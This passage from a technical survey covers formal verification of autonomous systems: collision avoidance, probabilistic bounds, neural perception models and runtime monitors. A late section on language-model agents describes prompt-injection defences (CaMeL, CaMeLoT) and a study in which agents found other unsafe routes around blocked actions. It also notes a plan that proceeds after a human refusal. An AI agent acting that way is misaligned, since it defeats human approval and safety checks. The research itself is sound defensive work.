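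Splitting still estimates the probability within a model whose distributions someone has to choose. The loader model's assumptions include uniform delays and obstacles that move only with or against the loader. If people in the real quarry mostly cross from the side, even a million runs would not correct the estimate. In his dissertation, *Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Gu (2022) considers statistical model checking suitable when obstacles appear according to known probabilities, but insufficient when they may appear anywhere at any time and move in any direction.

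### A coarser model with every run

For that case, Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues built a discrete-time model of a generic autonomous vehicle with the same avoidance algorithm and checked it exhaustively in *Formal Verification of Collision Avoidance for Nonlinear Autonomous Vehicle Models*. They removed the difficult motion in two steps.

In the first step, they replace the vehicle's curved path with the straight segments of its reference path. A real vehicle cannot follow sharp corners exactly, but its controller keeps pulling it back. If the tracking error has a Lyapunov function, a measure of the error that works like an energy the controller keeps in check, then a result by Fan, Miller and Mitra limits how far the vehicle can stray. Let L be that limit. The first theorem says that the real vehicle reaches its goal without a collision if the reference path

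- reaches a point at least L inside the goal area;
- stays more than L away from every fixed obstacle;
- stays more than L away from every moving obstacle, comparing the stretches of path that each covers shortly before and after the present moment.

The proof is that the real vehicle is always within L of the reference path, so it cannot touch anything farther than L from that path.

In the second step, they look at the positions only once every ε seconds. The flap controller showed how such a model can miss a violation between two samples, so the second theorem limits the step to

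ε ≤ L/V,

where V is the highest speed of any moving obstacle, and L now also includes the obstacle's own deviation from a straight line. With L = 1 metre and V = 5 m/s, the model must take a sample at least every 0.2 seconds.

An obstacle cannot cross the vehicle's path unnoticed between two samples. If it were more than L from the path at both samples, it would have to travel more than L to reach the path, but in one step it can travel at most Vε, which is no more than L.

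The proof assumes that an obstacle which comes too close must cross the path, which is not quite true. Suppose L is 1 metre and an obstacle passes the end of the vehicle's stretch of path at a distance of 0.9 metres. If one sample falls half a metre before the closest point and the next half a metre after it, the obstacle is √(0.9² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.03 metres away at both samples, so the model registers no violation. The error is small, because such an obstacle cannot come closer than √(1² − 0.5²) ≈ 0.87 metres. Requiring a distance of 1.12L instead of L at each sample would repair the theorem.

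The team expressed the discrete-time model as timed automata that act only at the end of each step. They checked it with UPPAAL STRATEGO, a version of UPPAAL built mainly to construct strategies for games. Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues explain in their 2021 conference paper on this work that they needed only its exhaustive model checking. The tool can also call external programs, so whenever the vehicle has to avoid something, the checker runs the compiled C code of the avoidance algorithm and uses the result. As with AJPF, the check therefore covers an implemented program, here embedded in a model of motion.

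The obstacles can vary freely in where and when they appear, which way they head and, in one scenario, how fast they move. They keep to a straight line for several steps before their motion can change again. The team checked whether the distance never falls below the margin (□¬collision) and whether the vehicle eventually arrives and stops (◇stopped).

### Faults in the avoidance algorithm

The published algorithm failed in every scenario. The counterexamples revealed two faults:

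- When the obstacle was slower than the vehicle, the magnetic forces sometimes pulled the vehicle towards it until they were too close.
- When the two met head-on, the forces acted only along their shared line of travel. The vehicle drove backwards until it had enough distance, turned towards its next waypoint and met the obstacle again. This repeated until the vehicle reached the edge of the map, where the obstacle hit it.

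The team reversed the forces before the two got too close, and made the vehicle turn slightly when an obstacle approached head-on. They then repeated the checks on a server with 48 processors and 256 GB of memory:

| Scenario | Travel time | States | Time | No collision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One obstacle, 2 waypoints | 25 | 547,617 | 2.7 s | proved |
| One obstacle, 6 waypoints | 25 | 411,747 | 1.8 s | proved |
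| One obstacle, longer trip | 85 | 3,222,290 | 15.3 s | proved |
| One obstacle with three possible speeds | 15 | 12,317,809 | 1 min | proved |
| Two obstacles | 15 | 1,398,011 | 7.6 s | violated |

Even on a shorter trip, allowing three speeds instead of one multiplied the number of states by more than 20. With two obstacles, the checker found a collision within seconds, and the team left the repair to future work. The checker also proved that the vehicle always arrives in this scenario, which took 43 minutes and 227 million states. The model lets the vehicle keep driving after a collision, so this liveness property holds even in runs that include one.

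Gu and his co-authors overstate their case when they write that simulation or testing could not have detected these faults. A head-on meeting is an obvious test, and they report that a previous study of theirs had already found the cycle of retreating and returning.

The team reports no false alarms, but the method can produce them. The first theorem works in one direction only, because a reference path may pass within L of an obstacle while the real vehicle keeps clear. The model can also raise an alarm when the vehicle and an obstacle occupy the same spot at slightly different times. The two faults above look real, because the vehicle drives towards danger or ends up trapped. Confirming the collision with two obstacles would require replaying the counterexample with the full equations of motion. The team proposes statistical checks for cases where the distance falls below the margin but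 a collision is not certain.

The model leaves out obstacles that first appear too close for any vehicle to avoid, such as a person who steps out from behind a rock. Obstacles have one or three possible speeds, and positions are whole numbers. The team split the longer trip into three phases and checked each separately. This is valid if the vehicle starts each new phase in the same state as it would without an obstacle, which may not hold if an encounter is still in progress when a phase ends. Like the restrictions on the satellite's percepts, these simplifications become assumptions of any claim about a real quarry.

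### Two answers about the same algorithm

If delays and obstacles follow the chosen distributions, the simulations give 95% confidence that the original algorithm avoids collisions on at least 90% of trips. The exhaustive check shows that the repaired algorithm always avoids a collision when there is one obstacle that does not appear too close and moves at a listed speed, provided that the vehicle stays within its tracking limit and the margin allows for near passes.

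The simulated loader completed 36 consecutive runs without a collision, while the exhaustive check found that the same algorithm allowed collisions in every scenario. The two models differ, so we cannot conclude that the simulation missed a collision that was possible in its own model. But the comparison shows that 36 successful runs are weak evidence of safety when an algorithm's faults appear only if vehicles meet in a particular way.

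The exhaustive check does not show how often the collision with two obstacles would happen, which matters when deciding whether to repair it first. It also treats decisions as instantaneous, whereas in the simulation time passes while the loader's processes run. A slow computer could therefore cause a collision that only the simulation can show.

A frequency is enough for some purposes, such as scheduling, where an error of one per cent hardly matters. Gu reuses the hybrid automata to estimate how long vehicles take when they meet moving objects at random, and plans their work from those estimates.

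### Calculating a probability without sampling

Exact analysis has to account for every random outcome at once. Let Fₖ(s) be the probability that a run from state s becomes unsafe within k steps. F₀(s) is 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. For a safe state s,

Fₖ₊₁(s) = ∫ Fₖ(s′) κ(s, ds′),

where κ is, as before, the distribution of the state after one step. Each Fₖ is a function on uncountably many states, and it rarely has a formula that one could write down. If the model also leaves some choices open, such as when an obstacle turns, the calculation has to find the worst choice in every state. Simulation avoids this by assigning probabilities to the open choices, as UPPAAL SMC did with the delays.

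Exact methods work well when a model has few random variables. The tool hpnmg computes which values of these variables lead to a violation and integrates the probability over that region. On a sewage plant model with one random variable, it took about 0.1 seconds, whether the probability was about 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁶. Plain simulation with another tool, modes, took 1 second for the more frequent event and 865 seconds for the rarer one.

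A third tool, ProbReach, gave upper bounds for the same model in less than a minute each. In two of the four cases, its upper bound is lower than the value from hpnmg, by about 4% and 6%. These gaps are far larger than hpnmg's estimated error, and the competition report does not explain them. At least one tool must have given a wrong result or analysed a slightly different model.

### Upper bounds from coarser models

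As with the heater that could break, a coarser model can give an upper bound on the probability of failure. In *Safety Verification for Probabilistic Hybrid Systems*, Zhang, She and colleagues (2010) compute this bound by reusing ordinary hybrid tools. They first treat every random choice as nondeterministic and use such a tool to compute a finite over-approximation. Then they put the probabilities back on the corresponding steps. An algorithm can calculate the highest probability of failure in the resulting finite model, and the real probability is never higher.

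Several current tools instead divide the states into cells and calculate, for each pair of cells, the lowest and highest probability of moving from one to the other. Suppose a vehicle with a clear road gets close to an obstacle in the next step with a probability between 0.01 and 0.02, depending on its exact position. Once close, it collides in the following step with a probability between 0.001 and 0.005. The chance of a collision within two steps is then between 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵ and 0.02 × 0.005 = 10⁻⁴. Smaller cells narrow the range, but more of them are needed to cover the same states.

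A barrier certificate needs no cells. It is a function B of the state that is never negative, is at most γ at the start and at least λ in every unsafe state, and grows by at most c per step on average. If we stop each run when it becomes unsafe or after T steps, the average of B at the end is at most γ + cT. Since B is at least λ in the runs that failed, their probability is at most

(γ + cT)/λ.

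The tool PRoTECT searches for such functions among polynomials. For a room that starts between 19.5 and 20 °C, it proved in about a tenth of a second that the temperature stays between 17 and 23 °C with a probability of at least 0.999. The 0.999 is a proved lower bound and does not come from sampling, although the competition report calls it "confidence".

The exhaustive check of the avoidance algorithm allows an even simpler bound. If the proofs for one obstacle covered every realistic speed and position, a collision would require two obstacles at once, an obstacle that appears too close, or a vehicle that strays beyond its tracking limit. If these happen on at most 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01% of trips (invented figures), the chance of a collision on a given trip is at most their sum, 0.16%. This bound holds even if the three events tend to occur together, and it requires no probability for the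 direction in which a pedestrian walks. But it could be far too high, because most encounters with two obstacles may end harmlessly.

### What current tools can handle

The 2025 competition report shows how quickly the computation grows with the number of continuous variables. For a vehicle with seven such variables, the tool IntervalMDP.jl used 157,500 cells, which is only five to seven divisions per variable. It ran for about 31 hours in total and gave a guaranteed probability of reaching the target of zero, which is correct but useless. No cell lay entirely inside the target, so the tool could not guarantee arrival from any starting point.

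A heated building with seven variables gave a similar result. IntervalMDP.jl used 4.9 million cells and more than two hours of computing, but could guarantee only a probability below 10⁻¹⁰ that the temperature stays within half a degree of its target for six steps. SySCoRe first reduced the building to two variables and accounted for the resulting error. In 71 seconds, it found a controller that succeeds with a probability of about 0.97 from the best starting states. The tools may not have solved quite the same problem, because their developers disagree about the benchmark's equations. Still, simplifying the model well before analyzing it appears to help much more than using a finer grid.

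The largest continuous benchmark in the report is a chain of 50 variables with linear equations, but the two tools that were first applied to it in 2025 used versions with two and three variables. The benchmark with the most discrete states, a heated tank, has 576 discrete states and two continuous variables. The flap controller, which involved no probabilities, had more than a million discrete states.

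The organisers held no competition for stochastic models in 2024, and EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), the collected papers of the latest round, lists no report on stochastic models. The 2025 report refers readers to the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* for the underlying methods.

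## Vehicles that perceive through neural networks

The quarry models gave the vehicle the position of each obstacle it had to avoid, and the networks that Prebet and colleagues verified received positions and speeds. Many vehicles have to estimate such quantities from camera images, using a neural network. TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network, uses a picture of an airport taxiway to estimate how far the airplane is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing. A controller then steers by these estimates.

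Researchers usually model this system with five positions across the taxiway and three headings (left, straight and right). They add an error state for an airplane that leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the centreline.

If the network can output any estimate, two wrong ones are enough to reach the error state. Suppose the airplane is centred and pointing straight. The network estimates that it is pointing right, so the controller turns it left. If the network repeats this estimate, the controller turns the airplane further left and the angle exceeds the limit. A checker that supplied estimates at random, as AJPF supplies percepts, would find a violation of nearly any useful claim about where the airplane goes.

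A precise model is also infeasible, because it would have to describe every image the camera could take, in any light and weather, and the network's 24 layers. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) replace the combination of camera and network with a table of probabilities.

### From test images to probabilities

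The method builds on a study of TaxiNet by Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They had 11,108 images for which they knew the airplane's true state. In 7,035 of these, the airplane was pointing straight. The network classified 4,748 of them as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right, so the model gives these three estimates probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021 when the airplane is pointing straight.

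In general, let C(s, y) be the number of images taken in state s for which the network gave the estimate y. The probability of y in state s is then

α(s, y) = C(s, y) / Σ_y′ C(s, y′).

The controller g turns an estimate y into a steering command, and the dynamics f give the airplane's next state from its current state s and that command. The probability P(s, s′) of moving from s to s′ in one step is the sum of α(s, y) over all estimates y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′. The result is a finite model that PRISM can analyse, and the model's size does not depend on the size of the network.

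A single table for all conditions can mislead. Watson and colleagues divided the images into bright and dark ones and found that the network estimated the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. When the airplane was centred and straight, the network classified it correctly in 964 bright images and as "centred, pointing left" in 44. In the dark images, it was correct in 499 and chose "centred, pointing left" in 621. Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate table for each condition.

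### Composing scenarios

A scenario is a condition that holds for a given number of steps, such as darkness for 20 steps. Watson and colleagues summarise each scenario with a matrix A and a vector b. The entry A(s, s′) is the probability that an airplane starting in state s ends the scenario in state s′ without an error, and b(s) is the probability that it reaches the error state. If x is the distribution of starting states, the probability of an error is x · b.

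Two scenarios in a row have the summary

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂),

because the airplane either fails in the first or survives it and fails in the second. When the order of the scenarios is known, this calculation is exact for the model.

On a real taxiway nobody knows the order in advance. For that case there is a proof rule. Let φ be a condition on the starting distribution, and suppose that whenever φ holds at the start of any of the scenarios,

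- the probability of an error in that scenario is at most ε;
- the distribution at the end, given that no error occurred, satisfies φ again.

Then the probability of an error in k scenarios, in any order, is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The airplane survives the first scenario with probability at least 1 − ε. If it does, φ holds again, so the same bound applies to the next scenario, and so on.

Watson and colleagues illustrate the rule with a scenario that has two ordinary states. If we call them "off-centre" and "centred", the probabilities are:

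| Start | Ends off-centre | Ends centred | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-centre | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Centred | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Let φ require that neither state has a starting probability above 0.7. The worst permitted start is off-centre with probability 0.7, which gives an error probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17, above the bound of 0.15 given by Watson and colleagues. The airplane then ends off-centre with probability 0.48 and centred with probability 0.35. Dividing by the survival probability of 0.83 gives 0.58 and 0.42, so φ still holds. The opposite extreme, a start that is off-centre with probability 0.3, gives 0.37 and 0.63. All other permitted starts lead to values in between, so the rule applies with ε = 0.17.

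For two repetitions, the bound is 1 − 0.83² ≈ 0.311, while the exact value from the worst start is 0.17 + 0.48 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.301. For ten repetitions, the bound is 0.845 and the exact value is 0.802. If a second scenario also satisfied both requirements, the same bounds would cover every mixture of the two.

### An airplane and a model race car

For TaxiNet, each scenario lasts 20 steps. The following results assume at least a 90% chance that the airplane starts centred and straight, and they allow the worst possible distribution of the rest:

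| Sequence | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, dark | 0.551 |
| Both from pooled images | 0.307 |

The pooled table overstates the danger in bright light tenfold and badly understates it in the dark.

If bright and dark scenarios can follow each other in any order, the rule works with ε = 0.306. The bound after five scenarios is then 0.84, which is too high to support deploying the system. In bright light alone, from a good enough start, ε can be 0.01, and the bound after ten scenarios is 0.096.

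The other case study is a simulated race car that senses the track with lidar. Its scenarios are left turns, right turns and straight segments, and failing to finish a segment within 30 steps counts as an error. From a good start, the error probability is at most 0.069 over four right turns and at most 0.338 over four left turns. The car never fails on any number of straight segments. For any mixture of right turns and straights, ε is 0.13, but adding left turns raises it to 0.74. The controller is also told which kind of segment the car is on, so these figures exclude errors in identifying the segment type.

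Watson and colleagues advise taking the high error probabilities "with a grain of salt" because both models are very abstract. The comparison between left and right turns is probably more useful to a designer than any single figure.

Computing the summaries took about 80 seconds for TaxiNet and 6 minutes for the car, on one thread of an ordinary laptop. Computing all the worst-case values for fixed sequences then took less than 0.2 seconds. Running PRISM directly on a sequence is faster for short sequences (7 seconds for two bright scenarios) but took 482 seconds for 64 bright scenarios.

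### Whether the result is an over-approximation

The model over-approximates the order of the scenarios, because the rule covers all of them, but it does not over-approximate perception. The transfer theorem requires the model to have a matching step for everything the real system can do. An estimate that never occurred in the test images has probability zero, so the model has no step for it.

In the TaxiNet data, the airplane was pointing left in 2,101 images, and the network classified none of them as pointing right. Mistaking left for right is one of the most dangerous errors it could make, because the controller may respond by turning the airplane further left. If the images are independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of this error extends to 0.18%, or about one image in 570. The race car's perfect record on straight segments presumably also leaves room for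 a rare but dangerous error, since a large enough error in the estimated heading would send the car into the wall.

The model also assumes that the probabilities depend only on the condition and the discrete state. But successive images resemble each other, so a shadow that causes one wrong estimate will probably cause another a moment later. Suppose that the network is wrong in 10% of images and that three wrong estimates in a row cause a crash. The probability that three given images are all wrong is 0.001 if the mistakes are independent, but 0.1 if every mistake comes from a long shadow that spoils all three. Separate tables for bright and dark reduce this problem, but only for the conditions that the modeler separated.

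A discrete state also covers many real positions. "Centred" means anywhere within 1.6 metres of the line, and the network may do worse near the edge of that band than in the middle. The test images also have to remain representative, because snow or a different airport could invalidate the table. The model changes the light only between scenarios, so it does not cover a gradual dusk.

### Intervals in place of single probabilities

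Confidence intervals can deal with part of this. Each probability in the table becomes a range, as in the tools that divide states into cells, and the calculated chance of safety becomes a range too. Păsăreanu and colleagues tried this for TaxiNet with a tool called FACT, but could not get beyond a horizon of N = 4 within two hours, even after removing the transitions they had never observed. In a smaller case that they could analyze with and without those transitions, removing them changed the result very little.

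Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, developed a method that scales better and also allows for differences within a discrete state. Their example is a car that should brake for a stationary obstacle once its network detects it. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins.
2. For each bin, calculate a confidence interval for the probability of detection. For 95% confidence in the whole model with n bins, each interval needs a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/n, which is 99.75% for 20 bins.
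3. Fit a smooth curve to all the data, find how much it changes within each bin, and widen the interval by that amount at both ends.

If the widening in step 3 is large enough, the true probability of safety lies within the calculated range with at least the chosen confidence. Narrow bins contain few images and so have wide confidence intervals, while wide bins need more widening in step 3.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested this in the driving simulator CARLA. They collected 181,000 images from 500 drives at constant speed, then let the car brake for itself in another 500, starting 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s. It crashed in 330. The range from their method contained the measured safety probability for every bin width. The ranges from a model with single probabilities never did, and leaving out step 3 gave valid ranges only for narrow bins.

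This is much closer to an over-approximation, but the curve in step 3 is an estimate, so the widening could be too small. The confidence formula also treats the images as independent, although they came from only 500 drives and neighbouring images must have been very similar. Finally, the intervals describe only the conditions in which the data were collected.

### The weakest assumption on perception

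One can also avoid probabilities and ask which mistakes the vehicle can tolerate. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) again let TaxiNet report anything at any time. Instead of stopping at the resulting violations, they compute the weakest assumption A that rules them out. If M is the controller with the airplane's dynamics, N is any camera and network, and P is the safety property, then

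M ∥ N ⊨ P if and only if N ⊨ A.

The algorithm works backwards from the error state:

1. Mark every state from which an error follows before the network can give another estimate.
2. Group together the states that the observed signals cannot tell apart. If a group contains a marked state, mark the whole group.
3. Delete the marked groups. The remaining automaton accepts exactly the sequences that guarantee safety.

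With three positions and three headings, M has 99 states. An assumption about the estimates alone has 7 states and took less than a tenth of a second to compute. With 101 positions, M has 92,709 states, while the assumption has 301 and took 82 seconds to compute.

A version that also refers to the airplane's true state gives requirements that an engineer can read. For example, when the airplane is right of the centreline and pointing right, the network may report:

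- right of the line and pointing right, which is correct;
- right of the line and pointing straight;
- centred and pointing right.

All three make the controller turn left. The network does not have to be accurate, provided that its mistakes lead to a safe command.

Dennis and colleagues had to write by hand the assumption that "safe" is correct, and it was stronger than a particular vehicle might need. Păsăreanu and colleagues use an algorithm to derive their assumption, and the proof that it is sufficient holds in any light and even under deliberate attacks on the camera. But they consider it infeasible to prove that TaxiNet satisfies the assumption. They propose using the assumption to train and test networks, or to monitor the network's estimates while the airplane moves.

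A monitor has no access to the airplane's true state, so it has to use the stricter version, which refers only to estimates. Calculations from a table of probabilities like the one above show that the probability of TaxiNet violating this version approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. A violation does not mean that the airplane has left the taxiway, but an airplane that stopped at every violation would rarely complete a long route.

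### When a language model makes the decisions

People wrote the controllers for the airplane and the braking car, so engineers could still inspect the decision rules. In an agent built on a large language model, a neural network also makes the decisions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and verifying the plans of such agents, or enforcing safety rules on them, and gives its lowest rating to the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims.

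In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) check agents that use tools such as e-mail or a security team's software. They start from CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design in which one language model turns the user's request into a short program in restricted Python before the model sees any outside data. A second model, which cannot use tools, extracts information from messages and documents. Instructions hidden in a message can therefore corrupt a value in the program but cannot change the program's steps.

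This Python plan takes the place of the readable agent program. CaMeLoT translates it into a finite automaton and checks it with the model checker nuXmv before any tool runs. The environment model is coarse:

- At each "if", the plan may take either branch.
- A loop may repeat any number of times.
- The content of replies is left out, and only their origin counts. The model marks a value as tainted if it comes from an untrusted source, or if its origin is uncertain before the plan runs. Anything calculated from a tainted value is also tainted.

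Suppose a plan reads a channel's messages, has the second model find Bob's e-mail address in them and sends a message to that address. Whatever the messages contain, the plan violates the rule that a recipient must never be tainted. The counterexample goes back to the first language model as a request to repair the plan, and the check starts again.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven properties for an agent that handles security alerts. Two of them, in the notation used so far, are:

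□(create_ticket → ◇(resolve ∨ escalate))

□(isolate_host → approval_requested)

The researchers altered a safe plan in seven ways, each violating one property, and CaMeLoT caught all seven. A simplified version of CaMeL's checks, which cover one tool call at a time, caught one of the seven. This is unsurprising, since the researchers chose the properties to go beyond what CaMeL can express. CaMeLoT also caught all four unsafe plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in response to requests designed to provoke them.

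On 97 ordinary tasks without attacks, both systems allowed 42 plans that worked, blocked 17, and allowed 22 that failed to do what the user wanted. CaMeL alone completed 7 tasks and CaMeLoT alone completed 9, mostly because CaMeL also checks facts known only at run time, such as who may read a file.

The second property has a familiar weakness because it requires the agent to ask for approval but not to receive it. In the safe plan, the agent requests approval and then isolates the computer without looking at the answer. The verified plan would therefore continue after a human refusal unless the approval tool itself stopped it. Loops can also cause false alarms about liveness, as in the traffic-light example, unless one assumes that every loop ends.

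AJPF checks a Gwendolen program once, and the result covers every later run in the modelled environment. CaMeLoT has to check each new plan the language model writes, because a result for one plan does not cover the next. Blocking unsafe steps also does not ensure that the agent finishes its work. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of agents that carry out transactions. Even when a safeguard stopped 94% of their unsafe actions, in most settings the agents finished fewer than one task in twenty without a mistake or a violation, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed.

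Some agents follow a fixed workflow graph written by a developer. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically and checks every path through it, for example to see if any path reaches a sensitive tool without human review. The check takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. It covers any text the language model might produce, as long as the text cannot change the graph.

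Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, do without a readable program. They start from a complete probabilistic model of a small environment, such as a frozen lake with 16 squares. In each state that the agent can reach, they describe the situation to the language model, ask for an action, and add the action's possible outcomes to the model being checked. The checker Storm then calculates the exact probability of an event such as falling through the ice. The method requires an agent that has no memory and always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Rewording the prompt could change any answer, so it would require repeating the whole check.

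## Detecting when the world leaves the environment model

Supplying every combination of inputs soon takes too much computation. Dennis and colleagues left most percepts out of each satellite proof, and the platoon's environment automata supplied only plausible inputs. Such a proof holds only while the agent's actual inputs stay within the restriction, and it cannot show when they no longer do.

In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) generate two programs from a single statement of the restriction. One is the environment model that AJPF uses. The other is a monitor that runs alongside the finished system and raises an alarm when events break the restriction. Their example is the cruise control agent, whose four percepts can occur in 16 combinations. They assume that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when the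 car reports "safe", which leaves 10.

### Trace expressions

Ferrando and colleagues express such restrictions as trace expressions, which describe the permitted sequences of events. An event here is the appearance or disappearance of a percept, or an action by the agent. The operators are:

- ε, the empty sequence;
- ϑ : τ, an event of type ϑ followed by a sequence from τ;
- τ₁ · τ₂, a sequence from τ₁ followed by one from τ₂;
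- τ₁ ∨ τ₂ and τ₁ ∧ τ₂, a sequence that fits at least one of the two, or both;
- τ₁ | τ₂, a sequence from each, interleaved in any order;
- ϑ ≫ τ, a sequence whose events of type ϑ fit τ, whatever the other events are.

An expression may refer to itself, which allows endless sequences. Let +safe and −safe mean that the percept "safe" appears or disappears, and +acc and −acc the same for "driver accelerates". The rule that the driver accelerates only when it is safe then becomes:

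```
N = (+safe : S) ∨ (−safe : N) ∨ (−acc : N)
S = (+acc : A) ∨ (−safe : N) ∨ (+safe : S) ∨ (−acc : S)
A = (−acc : S) ∨ (+acc : A) ∨ (+safe : A)
```

Neither percept is present in N, only "safe" is present in S, and both are present in A. Starting from N, the sequence +safe, +acc, −acc, −safe leads through S, A and S back to N, so the rule permits it. The sequence +safe, +acc, −safe fails at the last event because A has no option that begins with −safe.

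Even this small example shows the assumption is too strong. If the car ahead brakes while the driver is accelerating, "safe" becomes false before the driver can release the accelerator, so any driver with a reaction time above zero will sometimes break the rule.

### Generating the model and the monitor

Trace expressions are hard to write by hand. In a longer version of the work, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems*, add a simple language called EAASL and a compiler that translates it into trace expressions. It has three kinds of constraint:

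- "When" constraints: whenever one percept is present, another must be present (or absent).
- "Before" constraints: one percept or action must occur before another percept can.
- "Cause" constraints: a given action always produces a given percept.

To build the environment model, the software lists every set of percepts that satisfies the "when" constraints. Each time the agent acts or sleeps, the model picks one of these sets at random, and AJPF explores every choice. A "cause" constraint rules out sets that lack the required percept just after the action. For a "before" constraint, the model records whether the first event has happened and excludes the second until it has.

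The monitor uses the trace expression directly. The abstraction engine and the program that links it to the sensors and motors report each event to the monitor, which replaces its current expression with whatever remains after that event, as in the move from N to S above. If the current expression doesn't allow the event, the monitor logs an error.

The second case study is a simulated Mars rover that patrols four points. It has eight percepts, which report things such as a completed movement or an open camera mast. The savings were large:

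| Agent | Constraints | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 2018 | none | 4,906 | 30 min 37 s |
| Cruise control, 2018 | 2 | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |
| Cruise control, 2021 | none | 7,378 | 12 min 7 s |
| Cruise control, 2021 | 2 | 2,947 | 4 min 33 s |
| Mars rover, 2021 | none | ran out of memory | – |
| Mars rover, 2021 | 9 | 10,438 | 51 s |

For cruise control, the property was

□(B safe → □◇(B safe ∨ B braking)).

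Once the car has believed it is safe, it must keep returning to a state in which it believes that it is safe or that it is braking.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the agent so that it could no longer overrule the driver. The property failed when every input was allowed, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from ever braking. AJPF still proved the property with the restricted model. In a motorway simulator, they caused a crash by accelerating when it was unsafe, and the monitor logged an error at the moment they accelerated.

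Some of the savings come from excluding ordinary behaviour. One of the 2021 constraints requires the driver to accelerate before the car can report that it is at the speed limit. Ferrando and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a car must accelerate to reach the limit, but the percept refers to the driver's pedal, and the agent's main job is to accelerate without the driver. The proof therefore omits any trip on which the agent brings the car up to speed by itself. The monitor would raise an alarm on the first such trip, which is a good reason to have a monitor. A better constraint would require either the agent or the driver to accelerate first, but EAASL could express this only in part, because each "before" constraint names a single earlier event.

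The 2018 paper's formula for the permitted sets has a different problem. It requires exactly one of two mutually exclusive events, where it should require at most one. Taken literally, the formula leaves 4 combinations instead of 10, and in all of them the driver is pressing a pedal, so the agent never drives. This may be only a misprint, and the 2021 article gives a correct condition for its "when" constraints. But a monitor could not detect such an error, because it works from the trace expression, which allows the driver to press neither pedal. It would therefore raise no alarm in situations that AJPF had never explored.

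### What an alarm adds to the proof

Suppose AJPF has proved a safety property □¬bad for the restricted model, and the monitor has accepted every event so far. If the model and the monitor permit the same sequences, the run so far is also the start of a run in the model, so nothing bad has happened yet. The proof alone depends on an unchecked assumption, but together with the monitor it guarantees that no violation occurs before the first alarm.

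Ferrando and colleagues have not yet proved that the model and the 2021 monitor permit the same sequences, and in one respect they don't. In the model, as in the satellite study, percepts change only when the agent acts or sleeps, but the monitor accepts a change at any time.

The guarantee also does not cover liveness. If the model assumes that a plan eventually arrives, no finite wait can show that the assumption is false, because the plan could still arrive later. A monitor can check such an assumption only if an engineer adds a deadline.

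Even a "cause" constraint may not fail immediately. In one test, the researchers prevented the rover's mast from opening. After the order to open the mast, the constraint allows only the report "mast open", but the monitor didn't raise an alarm until the agent gave its next order, to turn the wheels. If the agent had waited for the mast to open, there would have been no further event to trigger the alarm.

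The monitor is fast, taking about 0.5 milliseconds per event for the car and 0.68 for the rover, regardless of how long the system had been running, and memory use hardly changed. At 30 m/s, a car travels 1.5 centimetres in half a millisecond, then another 60 metres if a person needs two seconds to take over. Ferrando and colleagues suggest handing control to a human or a failsafe system, but their prototype only logs the error. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying a response and a deadline for every monitored assumption, because an alarm only helps if there is still time to intervene safely.

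*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, distinguishes monitors that check only past measurements from predictive monitors, which forecast imminent violations to give earlier warning. However, the forecast needs its own model, which may also be wrong.

An alarm does not always mean danger, since a driver who briefly touches both pedals breaks an assumption but may cause no harm. Ferrando and colleagues leave distinguishing harmless violations from dangerous ones to future work.

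More seriously, danger does not always cause an alarm. Suppose a dirty sensor makes the abstraction engine report "safe" when the car ahead is ten metres away, and the driver accelerates. The monitor receives +safe and then +acc, moves from N to S to A, and accepts both. The car may crash even though no event broke the rule. The same would happen if an engineer had left a term out of the safe-distance formula. Monitors derived from hybrid proofs would catch the wrong formula, but they could also miss the danger if a measurement were false.

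### A drone in changing weather

In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues describe the environment as a nondeterministic finite automaton. Each state is a set of facts about the world and new tasks for the agent, and a function δ gives the possible next states. In every reasoning cycle, the environment moves to one of these states, then the agent perceives everything in it and carries out one step.

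Actions change the environment but not the agent's beliefs, so the agent learns whether an action worked only when it next perceives the world. The search-and-rescue robot instead recorded its new position before it had moved.

Their example is a drone that patrols until it detects an object and then returns to base. If the weather turns harsh, it should park and wait. Objects and harsh weather may appear at any time. The researchers wrote the agent in CAN, a formal language for BDI agents. The tool BigraphER generated all reachable states, and PRISM checked them, here without using probabilities.

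The drone should never return to base in harsh weather, but PRISM found that it could, in two situations:

- The drone is dealing with harsh weather when an object appears. Detecting the object completes the patrol goal, so the agent stops waiting and flies home.
- The weather turns harsh just after a detection, and the plan for returning does not check the weather.

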